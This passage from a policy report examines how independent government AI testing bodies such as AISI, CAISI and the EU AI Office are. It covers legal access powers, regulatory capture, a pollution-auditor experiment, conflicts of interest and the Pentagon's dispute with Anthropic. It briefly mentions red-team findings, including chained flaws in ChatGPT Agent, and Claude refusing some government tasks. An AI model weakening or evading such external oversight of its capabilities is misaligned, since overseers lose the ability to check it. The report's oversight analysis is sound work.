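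A foreign testing body might get access as a trusted partner. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify. Even if AISI did, the order would give it access only after the US government's review period.

Altman said in September that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review, and called the process productive. It is uncertain how many other companies have submitted models, since nobody has to disclose it.

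### What refusal costs in the US

Companies face no formal penalty for refusing to join the framework, but it relies on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces", a source told Axios. In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray expects that the voluntary arrangements could become something companies feel they have to comply with.

Executive Order 14409 does not change the government's other powers. In June 2026 the government imposed export controls on Fable, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos, because officials feared that foreign adversaries would use the model to attack American companies and infrastructure. It later told OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 (SiliconANGLE, *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework*, 2026). The Congressional Research Service describes the action against Anthropic as a requirement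 to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities and suggests that Congress consider how such steps affect companies' compliance.

Neither company is known to have refused a test, so these were not punishments for refusal. But a developer deciding whether to submit its next model knows that the same government can stop or slow the release. Submitting a model also has risks, because the government may ask probing questions about how the developer built and trained it, and may find a reason to intervene. Testing is therefore voluntary in law, but commercial pressure makes it less so in practice.

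### The EU's power to demand access

The EU AI Act gives the Commission, acting through the AI Office, the right to evaluate general-purpose models, and developers who refuse risk a fine. Article 92 allows an evaluation when a developer's answers to the AI Office's requests for information are not enough to judge whether it complies with the Act. It also allows one when the office wants to investigate *systemic risk*, which is roughly the danger that a very capable model could do large-scale harm across the EU. A warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists can trigger an investigation of systemic risk.

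The office may hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the developer about the developer's own tests and safeguards before it asks for access. A formal request must include its legal basis, the reasons for it, the deadline and the fines for not complying. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing.

Article 92 provides for access through an API, the connection that software uses to send requests to a model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording could plausibly cover the model's internal reasoning or a version without safeguards, and perhaps the weights, but the article names none of these. A developer could argue that a request for any of them was not appropriate for the purpose, and the Court of Justice of the EU would ultimately have to decide.

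Under Article 93, the Commission may then request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding.

Under Article 101, a developer that intentionally or negligently denies access can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros, the limit would be 600 million euros. The same limit applies to giving misleading answers and to ignoring a measure under Article 93. A large developer could afford such a fine, but the Commission has other powers, including restricting sales of the model in the EU. The developer could avoid the procedure only by keeping the model off the European market.

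### Whether the Commission can test before release

The Commission can clearly test a model that is already on the EU market, but it has no general right to examine every new model before it enters the market.

It is less clear whether the Commission could demand a particular model before release. Article 92 doesn't mention timing. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market. A developer could cite both the exclusion and the definition to refuse. The Commission could reply that some duties begin earlier. A developer must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the Act's threshold for systemic risk, which depends mainly on how much computing went into training. This can happen before training ends. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission also took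 the view that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk covers a model's whole life cycle, starting with the main training run.

The same guidelines treat later versions that a developer builds from one main training run as the same model. If an earlier version is already on sale in Europe, the Commission would have a stronger case for examining its unreleased successor. Stan's report that the Commission can evaluate models before release is too simple. A developer can invite it to do so, but its case would be weakest for a completely new model, and a legal demand to examine one could end in court.

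By mid-September 2026 the Commission was known to have used only the mildest of these powers, when it sent formal requests for information on 29 August. It is not known to have carried out an evaluation under Article 92 since then, so it is unclear how a developer would respond to a formal demand for access.

### Reports and outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

The Act also requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models themselves. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, describes how they can do this. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still show the Commission that it complies with the Act in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

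Under that chapter, a developer gives the AI Office a report on the model's risks, tests and safeguards by the time the model goes on the market. A developer acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 working days late if it supplies an interim version, so people may already be using the model when the full report arrives. The office also doesn't get the model itself, so it depends on what the developer chose to test and how well it did so.

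The Code partly makes up for this by calling for independent external evaluators as well as the developer's own staff. These evaluators should have adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards. A developer doesn't need them if the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer has searched properly and found nobody qualified. The developer appoints the evaluators, which can be private firms. It could ask AISI, but the Code does not require it to involve any public body.

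### Bills for a statutory testing power

Neither the UK nor the US has given its testing body a legal right to examine models. In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. It won the election, but AISI still has no statutory basis.

Among the proposals in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, comes closest to giving the government the power to test models. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and forbid developers to release an advanced model without taking part. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 (H.R. 6356) would also require evaluation of some models before release, but it mainly addresses discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. The Great American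 Artificial Intelligence Act, which covers security testing of frontier models, was still a discussion draft when the Congressional Research Service listed it in July 2026. None of these proposals is known to have become law, and bills that Congress has not passed by the end of its term in early January 2027 will lapse.

The administration has continued to rely on voluntary commitments. In December 2026 its officials met the six companies that had signed the White House accord in September, and the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor the safety of their models, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The published milestones do not include access for CAISSI or any other public testing body.

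## What makes a testing body independent of developers

An auditor that a company chooses and pays has a reason to please that company. Taxpayers fund AISI, CAISI and the AI Office, so these bodies don't depend on developers for income. But they need access to developers' models, hire from the same small pool of specialists as developers do, and get much of their information about a model from the company that built it. Economists and political scientists have studied such pressures for more than fifty years under the name "regulatory capture". An experiment with pollution auditors in India shows that better incentives can make a large difference.

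### How economists explain capture

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry, as a rule, acquires its regulation and is its main beneficiary. He disputed the idea that governments regulate industries mainly to protect the public. He listed four things an industry may want from the state: subsidies, barriers against new competitors, measures that weaken substitute products (butter producers wanted to suppress margarine), and fixed prices.

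One of Stigler's examples was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-distance freight to them. Limits were higher in states with better roads, in states where farmers owned many trucks, and in states where the average rail journey was long, so trucks competed less with the railways. In Texas and Louisiana, trucks serving two or more railway stations could carry only 7,000 pounds, half the limit for trucks serving only one. Stigler had no doubt that the railways played a part in that rule.

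Stigler's list suggests that a captured AI tester might be too strict with a large developer's competitors, as well as too lenient with the developer itself. The developer might welcome a costly test that smaller competitors can't afford, or alarming findings about open-weight models that customers could use instead of its own product.

Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article. According to a fiftieth-anniversary assessment on ProMarket, his most famous sentence is an overstatement. He also focused more on how industries win favours from legislators than on what happens inside regulatory agencies.

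*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) presents a mathematical model of a firm, an agency that supervises it, and Congress, which makes the decisions but relies on the agency for information. The firm knows whether its costs are low or high. The agency discovers which with probability *p* and otherwise learns nothing. It can't invent evidence, so if it has learned nothing, it can only say so. If it knows the truth, it can either report it or claim to have found nothing.

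A low-cost firm makes an extra profit, Δ, if Congress doesn't know how low its costs are. Giving the agency a benefit worth one dollar costs the firm 1 + λ dollars, because bribes are risky and favours are an inefficient way to pay someone. The most the firm can offer for the agency's silence is therefore Δ / (1 + λ). If Δ is $100 million and λ is 4, the maximum is $20 million. Congress can prevent such a deal by making honesty worth at least that much to the agency, or by reducing Δ. Laffont and Tirole (1991) describe reducing interest groups' stakes as the natural response to the threat of capture. They also find that a group has more power when it benefits from Congress knowing less than the industry does.

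A tester of frontier models has a similar choice. A successful attack is strong evidence that testers can't easily fake, like the correct password hash in Zero Energy. A report of finding nothing is easier to slant, because outsiders can't tell whether the model was weak or the test was half-hearted. A developer has a lot to lose if a bad result would delay a release. AISI and CAISI can't block a release themselves, so a bad result harms the developer less, and the developer has less reason to influence them. Their lack of that power also makes their tests less useful to the public.

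In Laffont and Tirole's model, *p* can depend entirely on the agency's budget for investigation. This assumption fits AI testing badly because, under voluntary testing, the developer also affects *p* by deciding whether to share an AI model, which version to share, and for how long.

### What would count as proof

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that people see capture behind almost every failure of regulation. One of their examples is a letter that the lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railway president in 1892. Olney advised him not to try to abolish the new federal railway commission, because such a commission would increasingly adopt the railways' view as it grew older. Historians have often quoted the letter as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one interested lawyer predicted, not what the commission did.

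To show capture, they say, an accuser must do three things. First, the accuser must define the public interest in a way that others could show to be wrong. Second, the accuser must show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's. Third, the accuser must show that the industry intended the shift and worked for it effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. It isn't enough to show that the industry benefits, since every policy benefits someone.

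Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, where regulation still does more good than harm despite the industry's influence, from strong capture, where the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or entirely replaced. In the book's conclusion, they suspect strong capture is far less common. The distinction matters for AI because a somewhat lenient tester may still find dangerous flaws that the developer then fixes.

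To show that AISI or CAISI has been captured, an accuser could define the public interest as an accurate report of what a model can do. A repeat test by another team could then show that the original report was too mild. Messages in which a developer threatened to withhold its next model, followed by a change in the findings, would be good evidence of intent and effect. Nobody is known to have shown all this about either body. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that CAISI's tests may be rigorous but are not independent of industry influence, citing its voluntary agreements and its role as industry's contact point. Those facts make capture plausible but don't prove it.

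New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls the Carpenter–Moss definition "exceptionally demanding", since people rarely agree on what the public interest is. The definition is even harder to meet in AI testing because confidentiality means outsiders seldom see what a tester found before it wrote its report. A lack of proof is therefore only weak evidence that a tester hasn't been captured. Just as banks require two signatures without waiting for a theft, governments can guard against capture without first proving it.

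### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required a yearly audit of factories that could pollute heavily. Each factory chose a private auditor and paid the fee. The system had safeguards on paper. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

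Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a new system together with the state's pollution regulator. Their sample had 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 of them in the new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, and the plant had to use that auditor.
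- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges visited without warning and repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the re-checks earned more. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

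Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit. Auditors often put the false reading just below the limit, where it would look less suspicious than a very clean result. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report compliance falsely, a fall of 23 percentage points.

Pollution also fell at plants in the new system. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found it was lower by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure that accounts for how much readings normally vary. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

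Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. This weakens any defence of a testing arrangement that relies on the good character of its staff.

The researchers introduced the four parts together, so they can't say how much each contributed. They do have weaker evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without re-checks, for example, a plant could still make side payments to a well-paid auditor. They warn that the results may not apply to other sectors.

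### What carries over to AI testing

Public testing bodies already have something like Gujarat's central fund, because taxpayers pay for them. Paying private auditors of AI companies from such a fund would be a large change. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would oversee the accreditation of auditors, finance them partly through industry fees, and assign them to audits neutrally. This is close to the Gujarat design, except that companies would opt in to paying the fees.

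Testers are harder to assign at random when so few are competent. But the random draw in Gujarat was meant to stop plants choosing their auditors, and a testing body can do much the same by deciding for itself which staff work on which model. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl sees a drawback to random assignment for private auditors, because it removes the competition that supporters of an audit market expect to improve testing methods. But he also warns about letting clients choose, using the example of the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies for ratings, and if one was reluctant to give the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant one.

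Re-checking is the Gujarat measure that transfers best to AI testing. A second team could test the same version of a model with the same time and token limits. This is easier in one respect than re-checking a factory, because emissions vary from day to day but a stored copy of a model stays the same. Once a model is on sale, outsiders can also repeat any test that doesn't need the safeguards removed. Further work can change an apparently settled finding. CAISI, for example, discovered that two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that had seemed harmless allowed a working attack.

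A bonus for accuracy would work badly for testing AI models. In Gujarat, the auditor's reading could be compared with the result of a re-check. No re-check can establish the most a model can do, because every test gives only a lower bound. If two teams earned more when their results agreed, both might stop early. A testing body could instead reward a team for getting a model to do something that another team had missed.

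The legal duty behind the Gujarat scheme is the hardest part to copy. Under the old system, an honest auditor risked losing the client, much as a critical AI tester risks losing access to the next model. The reform could remove that risk because plants that failed to submit an audit could face closure. Developers have no comparable duty under British or American law. The regulator in Gujarat could also punish the plants that the audits exposed, even by cutting off their electricity, whereas AISI and CAISI can't punish anyone. Truthful reports might therefore change developers' behaviour less than they changed the plants'.

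### Budgets, computing power and tools

The usual budget figures are about $10 million a year for the US centre and roughly eight times as much for AISI, though the 2026 reorganisations may have changed both. In Laffont and Tirole's model, a larger budget raises the chance that the agency discovers the truth. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and a centre with an eighth of the money can afford far fewer such projects. It can borrow specialists from other agencies, as CAISI does, but it will be more tempted to rely on the developers' own tests.

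Developers' computing credits are a fairly small worry, at least for cyber tests. If the median costs were typical, the twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy would have cost about $2,000 at public prices, and the eleven completed runs of GPT-6 Astra about $4,700. Either testing body could pay that much. The cost rises if testers want to retrain a model or make thousands of attempts. Private companies own nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to Hatheway, and METR receives computing credits from the laboratories it works with. A public body can avoid relying on credits by paying the normal price, but it can't buy access to an unreleased model that the developer doesn't want to share, whatever its budget.

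Using a developer's tools is a less obvious form of dependence. The developer's engineers know the model well, so their scaffolding may bring out more of its ability, but their choices then affect the score. Testers can address this by running the model with the developer's tools and again with their own, and reporting both results.

### Staff who come from the companies

Laffont and Tirole thought that outright bribes were uncommon and that officials' hopes of a later job in the industry had a wider influence. They quote a former US assistant secretary of defence, who said that officers too strict with contractors might damage their chances of a second career. Friendships with people in the industry can have a similar effect. So can an official's wish for a quiet life, since companies can reward a friendly agency by not criticising it in public.

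These pressures are strong in AI because specialists are scarce and companies pay them well. Hatheway reports that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and that most of the researchers able to evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them. Testing bodies therefore recruit from those companies. Geoffrey Irving, whom AISI appointed as a research director in 2024, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Collin Burns, who briefly headed the US centre, came from Anthropic.

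Defenders of such hiring reply that the expertise is in the companies, so a strict separation would make the testers less competent. They are largely right. Testers who have never worked with frontier models may be bad at eliciting a model's capabilities, and a low score from an incompetent tester misleads the public just as much as one from a biased tester. Laffont and Tirole also acknowledge that bans on later jobs have drawbacks where expertise is scarce. A five-year ban on working for an AI company would probably put off many of the people AISI most needs.

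The need for expertise justifies hiring people from the companies, but it doesn't justify letting them keep their shares, test their former employer's models straight away, or discuss a job with a company while judging its product. A testing body can ban these things and lose little competence if it has enough staff to put someone else on the test. A small body may not, so a low budget makes conflicts of interest harder to avoid. The companies also don't have all the expertise. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading developers belong to, accepts that third-party assessments can supplement its members' expertise. Governments know things about weapons and cyber defence that they can't share with a company.

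The US and British governments both have general rules on conflicts of interest. US federal law forbids officials without a waiver to work on a matter that affects a company in which they hold a substantial stake or with which they are negotiating a job. It also restricts how former officials may represent a new employer before the government. British civil servants must declare relevant interests and may need permission to take some jobs after they leave. These rules can deal with a job offer, but not with a researcher's hope of a future offer from an AI laboratory.

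### What a conflict-of-interest rule has to cover

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has published AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations, meant for private evaluators. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises these conditions in detail, and the gaps it identifies are a useful checklist for public bodies too.

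| Possible conflict | AEF-1, according to Bak-Coleman | What a public body's rule would need |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Asks whether staff now work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not about recent jobs, past consulting or pending offers | Disclosure of work over several past years; no testing of a company during job talks with it |
| Competitors | Rules out control by the developer under test; a competitor's shareholding only requires disclosure | The same limits on ties to a rival as on ties to the developer |
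| Family and friends | Too lenient | Disclosure of close relatives' jobs and shares |
| Funders | Donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies | Disclosure of any outside funding, free computing and staff on loan |
| Future access | Not dealt with | Terms in the access agreement itself |

Other fields have closed some of these gaps. The scientific journal PNAS counts competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper. The two main American heart associations treat a tie to a company as relevant if the company's product competes with one under discussion. A panel member with such a tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects.

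Bak-Coleman reports that one of METR's evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job during an assessment of that company. METR could still answer "No" on the AEF-1 checklist, which covers only simultaneous employment. METR probably didn't hide the talks, since Bak-Coleman's evidence appears to come from its own disclosures. But a less open evaluator could have hidden them and still filled in the form truthfully. Bak-Coleman also cites Goodfire, one of the four outside evaluators that OpenAI chose in November 2026. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require disclosure but would not rule out the arrangement. Bak-Coleman adds that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

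An earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), describes the links between the forum's members and the industry. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. That post leaves open whether the evaluators are independent, but Bak-Coleman's later post on AEF-1 refers to "clearly captured evaluations". By Carpenter and Moss's standard, that claim is too strong, because he shows ties but not a distorted result.

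But Bak-Coleman also uses a different standard, taken from METR's own policy. Under this standard, a conflict matters if a reasonable outsider who knew all its details would have materially less trust in the assessment. This works better as a conflict-of-interest rule than requiring proof of capture. A judge, for example, steps aside from a relative's trial even if nobody has shown that the judge would be unfair.

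### Information that only the developer has

A tester can also lose its independence from a developer without any threat, favour or job offer. The developer has already run many tests and knows the model's history. Accepting this information is less work for the tester than producing its own, and it saves both sides time. But the tester then misses the same problems the developer missed, and the public sees what look like two independent opinions when there is only one.

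The remedy is to check a sample of the developer's claims independently, which requires enough access. In April 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, welcomed draft EU rules that would give the Commission much more access. The AI Act is vague about the technical means of access, but the draft named the weights, the infrastructure that runs the model, and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The institute argued that some systemic risks don't show up in tests through an API, and that clear rules would make long legal battles less likely.

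The access a developer gives its employees is a good benchmark for a testing body's access, even where no law requires the two to match. AISI or CAISI could ask a developer what its safety team can see and report any difference from what the testers can see. Readers would then know whether the testers had a fair chance of finding what the company's staff could find.

### The risk of losing the next model

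Developers' strongest leverage over AISI and CAISI is control of future access, because both bodies need developers' consent to test each new model. Bak-Coleman illustrates the problem with an invented evaluator who worries that he will lose both future evaluations and a job offer if his report isn't glowing.

Even a testing body that is not motivated by money might soften its reports to keep access to a developer's models. Suppose it expects to test four more models from a developer, and believes that a harsh report would raise the chance of losing access to all of them by 25 percentage points. Softening the report would then save one future test on average. Staff who care only about public safety might decide that this is worth a few milder sentences. But they would face the same choice with each later model, so they might never publish a harsh report.

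Developers have reasons not to punish a critical tester. Besides the usual drawbacks of refusing a test, they have to deal with the tester's government on many other matters. The record so far is mildly reassuring, because AISI reported striking results about Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026 and still got GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November. But a high score in a hacking test can also advertise a model's power. If a developer kept cooperating after a public report that its safeguards were poor, that would be stronger evidence that developers tolerate criticism.

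No developer is known to have withdrawn access because of a harsh report. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly considered withholding new models from AISI in September 2026, but this was because of a request from the White House. A developer could also punish a testing body less visibly, by shortening the testing period or providing a version with its safeguards on, and outsiders might never hear of it.

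Several measures would weaken a developer's hold over the testing body without a new law. An agreement could cover all of the developer's frontier models for several years, with a fixed minimum testing period, so that the developer couldn't reconsider access after each report. It could also limit the developer's review of drafts to factual errors and security-sensitive details. Within the testing body, one group of staff could negotiate access while another wrote the findings. The body could also promise to test every important model after release if it didn't get early access. A developer that refused early access would then face the same scrutiny later, without the chance to fix problems in private.

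A legal right to access, like the AI Office's, gives a testing body more independence because a developer can't withdraw access over a report it dislikes. The office will still want developers to cooperate, since prompt answers from their engineers are more useful than answers from their lawyers at the deadline. Without such a right, AISI and CAISI could still publish which models they asked for, when they got them and which requests developers refused. This list would reveal few technical secrets and would show the public whether access got worse after a critical report.

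## What makes a testing body independent of the government in office

Because AISI and CAISI are publicly funded, they don't rely on developers' fees, but they do depend on the government in office. That government may not want to delay a launch by a company that invests heavily, or may want a company it is in dispute with to look dangerous. The US centre had three heads between April and November 2026, while the government was in court against Anthropic, one of the developers whose models the centre tests.

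### Influence without changing a result

A minister who orders a tester to change a score takes a large risk, because several people would know and any of them might tell a journalist. Most influence can come before testing starts. A government that appoints the director can pick someone who shares its views, so it doesn't need to give orders. If it can also dismiss the director without notice, even a director with different views will think about what might annoy ministers before starting an awkward test.

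A testing body's reporting line determines who sees its findings first. An official who reads a draft before anyone else can ask for another week of checks or a milder summary, and can decide which departments get a copy. Findings are much less useful if a delay means they reach the developer after the model is released.

Money and timing can have similar effects. A government can fund tests of foreign models and leave little money for tests of domestic ones, even if every published result is correct. If two developers submit models in the same week and the testing body has enough staff to test only one at a time, the developer that goes first learns about its model's flaws earlier and may reach the market weeks ahead. AISI tried Zero Energy on OpenAI's models first, which gave OpenAI a headline. That case shows no sign of a political motive, but a government could produce the same effect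 on purpose.

A government can also use contracts, export controls or investigations against a developer without involving the testing body. The testers will hear about it and will know which findings about that developer would please their superiors.

### The US centre's changes of leadership

The White House removed Collin Burns as the centre's director in April 2026 after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. An ordinary conflict-of-interest rule could have kept him away from tests of Anthropic's models and let him do the rest of the job, though this would have been awkward in a small centre with few developers to test.

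His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. In June the government restricted access to Anthropic's newest models for nearly three weeks. During that time Fall took part in talks with the company's executives about restoring access, according to a Politico report cited in Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*. It makes sense for a scientist who understands the models to judge whether a developer has fixed a problem, but the talks also made the head of the testing centre a negotiator in a dispute between the government and a company he was supposed to test impartially.

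Fall resigned after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure, but the administration gave no reason for it (NDTV, *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, took over as the centre's acting director. He still held both posts in November, when the Associated Press reported that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

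| Event in 2026 | What supports it | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Burns leaves after four days | Undisputed | The reason, which rests on press reports |
| Fall resigns after three months | Confirmation by the Commerce Department | The reason |
| Raman becomes acting director | Confirmation by the Commerce Department | When a permanent director will follow |
| Staff receive a request to report informally to a White House office | Two unnamed former officials | Which office, what staff report to it, and whether any finding has changed |
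| Three senior officials are due to move to the White House | A press report in October | Whether they moved, and what happened to their old duties |

The two former officials asked for anonymity to protect staff who still work at the centre. The news agency knew who they were and what access they had, so their account is reasonable evidence that someone made the request, but weaker evidence of what happened afterwards, since neither still works there. The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions about CAISSI.

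The turnover matters even if every departure had an innocent explanation, because an acting director with a second full-time job has less time to defend the centre and less reason to begin a dispute that a permanent successor would have to settle.

### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced his Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* reports that they answer to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Neither the commerce secretary nor Raman is one of the four leaders.

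*Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force has no statutory authority. Its job is to review AI risks and how the government learns about breaches and hacks, according to its charter, which the Wall Street Journal obtained and Cybernews summarised in *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Clayton said the force had 120 days to write a report, which would be due in early February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, complained that nobody outside knew whether Clayton's role would include reviewing the most advanced models.

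CAISSI still formally belongs to NIST, and no known published document puts it under the force. The Associated Press did not name the White House office in the November report, so that office may or may not be the force. The force doesn't need formal power over CAISSI, because the president can instruct the commerce secretary, who can pass the instructions on to NIST.

The force's most visible work so far has dealt with the companies' own controls. Its members discussed those controls with the signatories of the White House accord in December. Reuters' account of that meeting does not mention CAISSI. In November, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group that works on technology, asked what role government testing plays if the largest companies also run their own evaluations and hire outside evaluators.

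### The dispute with Anthropic

The government's dispute with Anthropic began over a $200 million Pentagon contract. Anthropic, the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks, refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission for every lawful use. On 27 February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. Hegseth signed the formal finding four days later, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon then ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

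Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the government relied on two different laws. In August a federal court in California ruled for the company. The law at issue there, Section 3252, defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system, and the judge held that enforcing contract terms in good faith was neither sabotage nor subversion. The court also found that the supply-chain risk designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

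On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in that case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic had done so when it trained restrictions into Claude, and that the company's motives made no difference. The majority cited tasks Claude had refused for government users, although Anthropic had later resolved those cases.

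The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. In its view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for the company's opinions. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, who thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. Under the ruling, she wrote, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat.

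Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant it because that court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until a court decides otherwise, the second designation stays in force, and contractors must keep Claude out of their Pentagon work.

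The California judgment comes closest to an official finding that the US government punished a frontier developer for something other than the risk of its models. The appeals court's ruling weakens that evidence but does not eliminate it, because the two courts ruled on designations made under different laws. Neither court considered whether CAISI had tested Anthropic's models fairly. CAISI's agreement with the company is not known to have ended, and nobody has shown that the dispute distorted a test result.

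The dispute could still affect testing through the safeguards that developers build. AISI and CAISI treat strong safeguards as a reason to worry less about a model, whereas the Pentagon treated some of Anthropic's restrictions as a danger in themselves. In an October court filing supporting Anthropic's request, 17 former national security officials argued that no company can keep a promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation. This slightly overstates the problem, because the Pentagon objected to limits on its own use of Claude, not to the filters that stop the public from using it to make weapons. But a developer's lawyers might not want to rely on that difference.

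### What would count as evidence of favouritism

Showing favouritism requires comparing similar models. Good evidence would be that the government delayed only one of two models that came from different developers and had similar abilities and safeguards. A bad score for an Anthropic model would not prove favouritism by itself, because the score might be accurate.

Reasons given after a decision are also suspect. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a filing in which the former officials make this argument. Hegseth announced the outcome before he signed the finding, and the officials call this order "the hallmark of pretext". Many of them served in Democratic administrations, so they are hardly neutral, but the dates are a matter of record. The same check for a testing body is whether it set its pass mark and test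 plan before it saw the model.

Another sign that a testing body lacks independence would be a change in how it treats a developer after political relations shift, even though the model is the same. If a developer's executives settled a dispute with the White House and a stalled review ended the next week with no new safeguards, the testing body would need to explain the timing.

The order of testing could also provide evidence, but only over several rounds. CAISI had agreements with five developers by May 2026. If it tested their models in random order, each developer would come last in about a fifth of the rounds, so coming last once would not be evidence of bias. A developer already in dispute with the government, such as Anthropic, would have a 1 in 125 chance of coming last three times in a row. The chance that any one of the five would do so is 1 in 25. Developers finish their models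 at different times, so a better measure would be how long each one waited between submission and the first test. Neither CAISI nor the White House is known to publish those dates.

Hostile remarks are weaker evidence, but they are still relevant when the speaker has power over the matter. After the September ruling, Emil Michael wrote that "the hammer of justice has smashed" Anthropic's arguments. Nine days later he became one of the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force. A judge who had said this about a party would have to leave the case. Michael has no known role in testing, but if the force ever reviews models, Anthropic will have good grounds to ask that he stay out of decisions about its models.

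### The case for closeness to the White House

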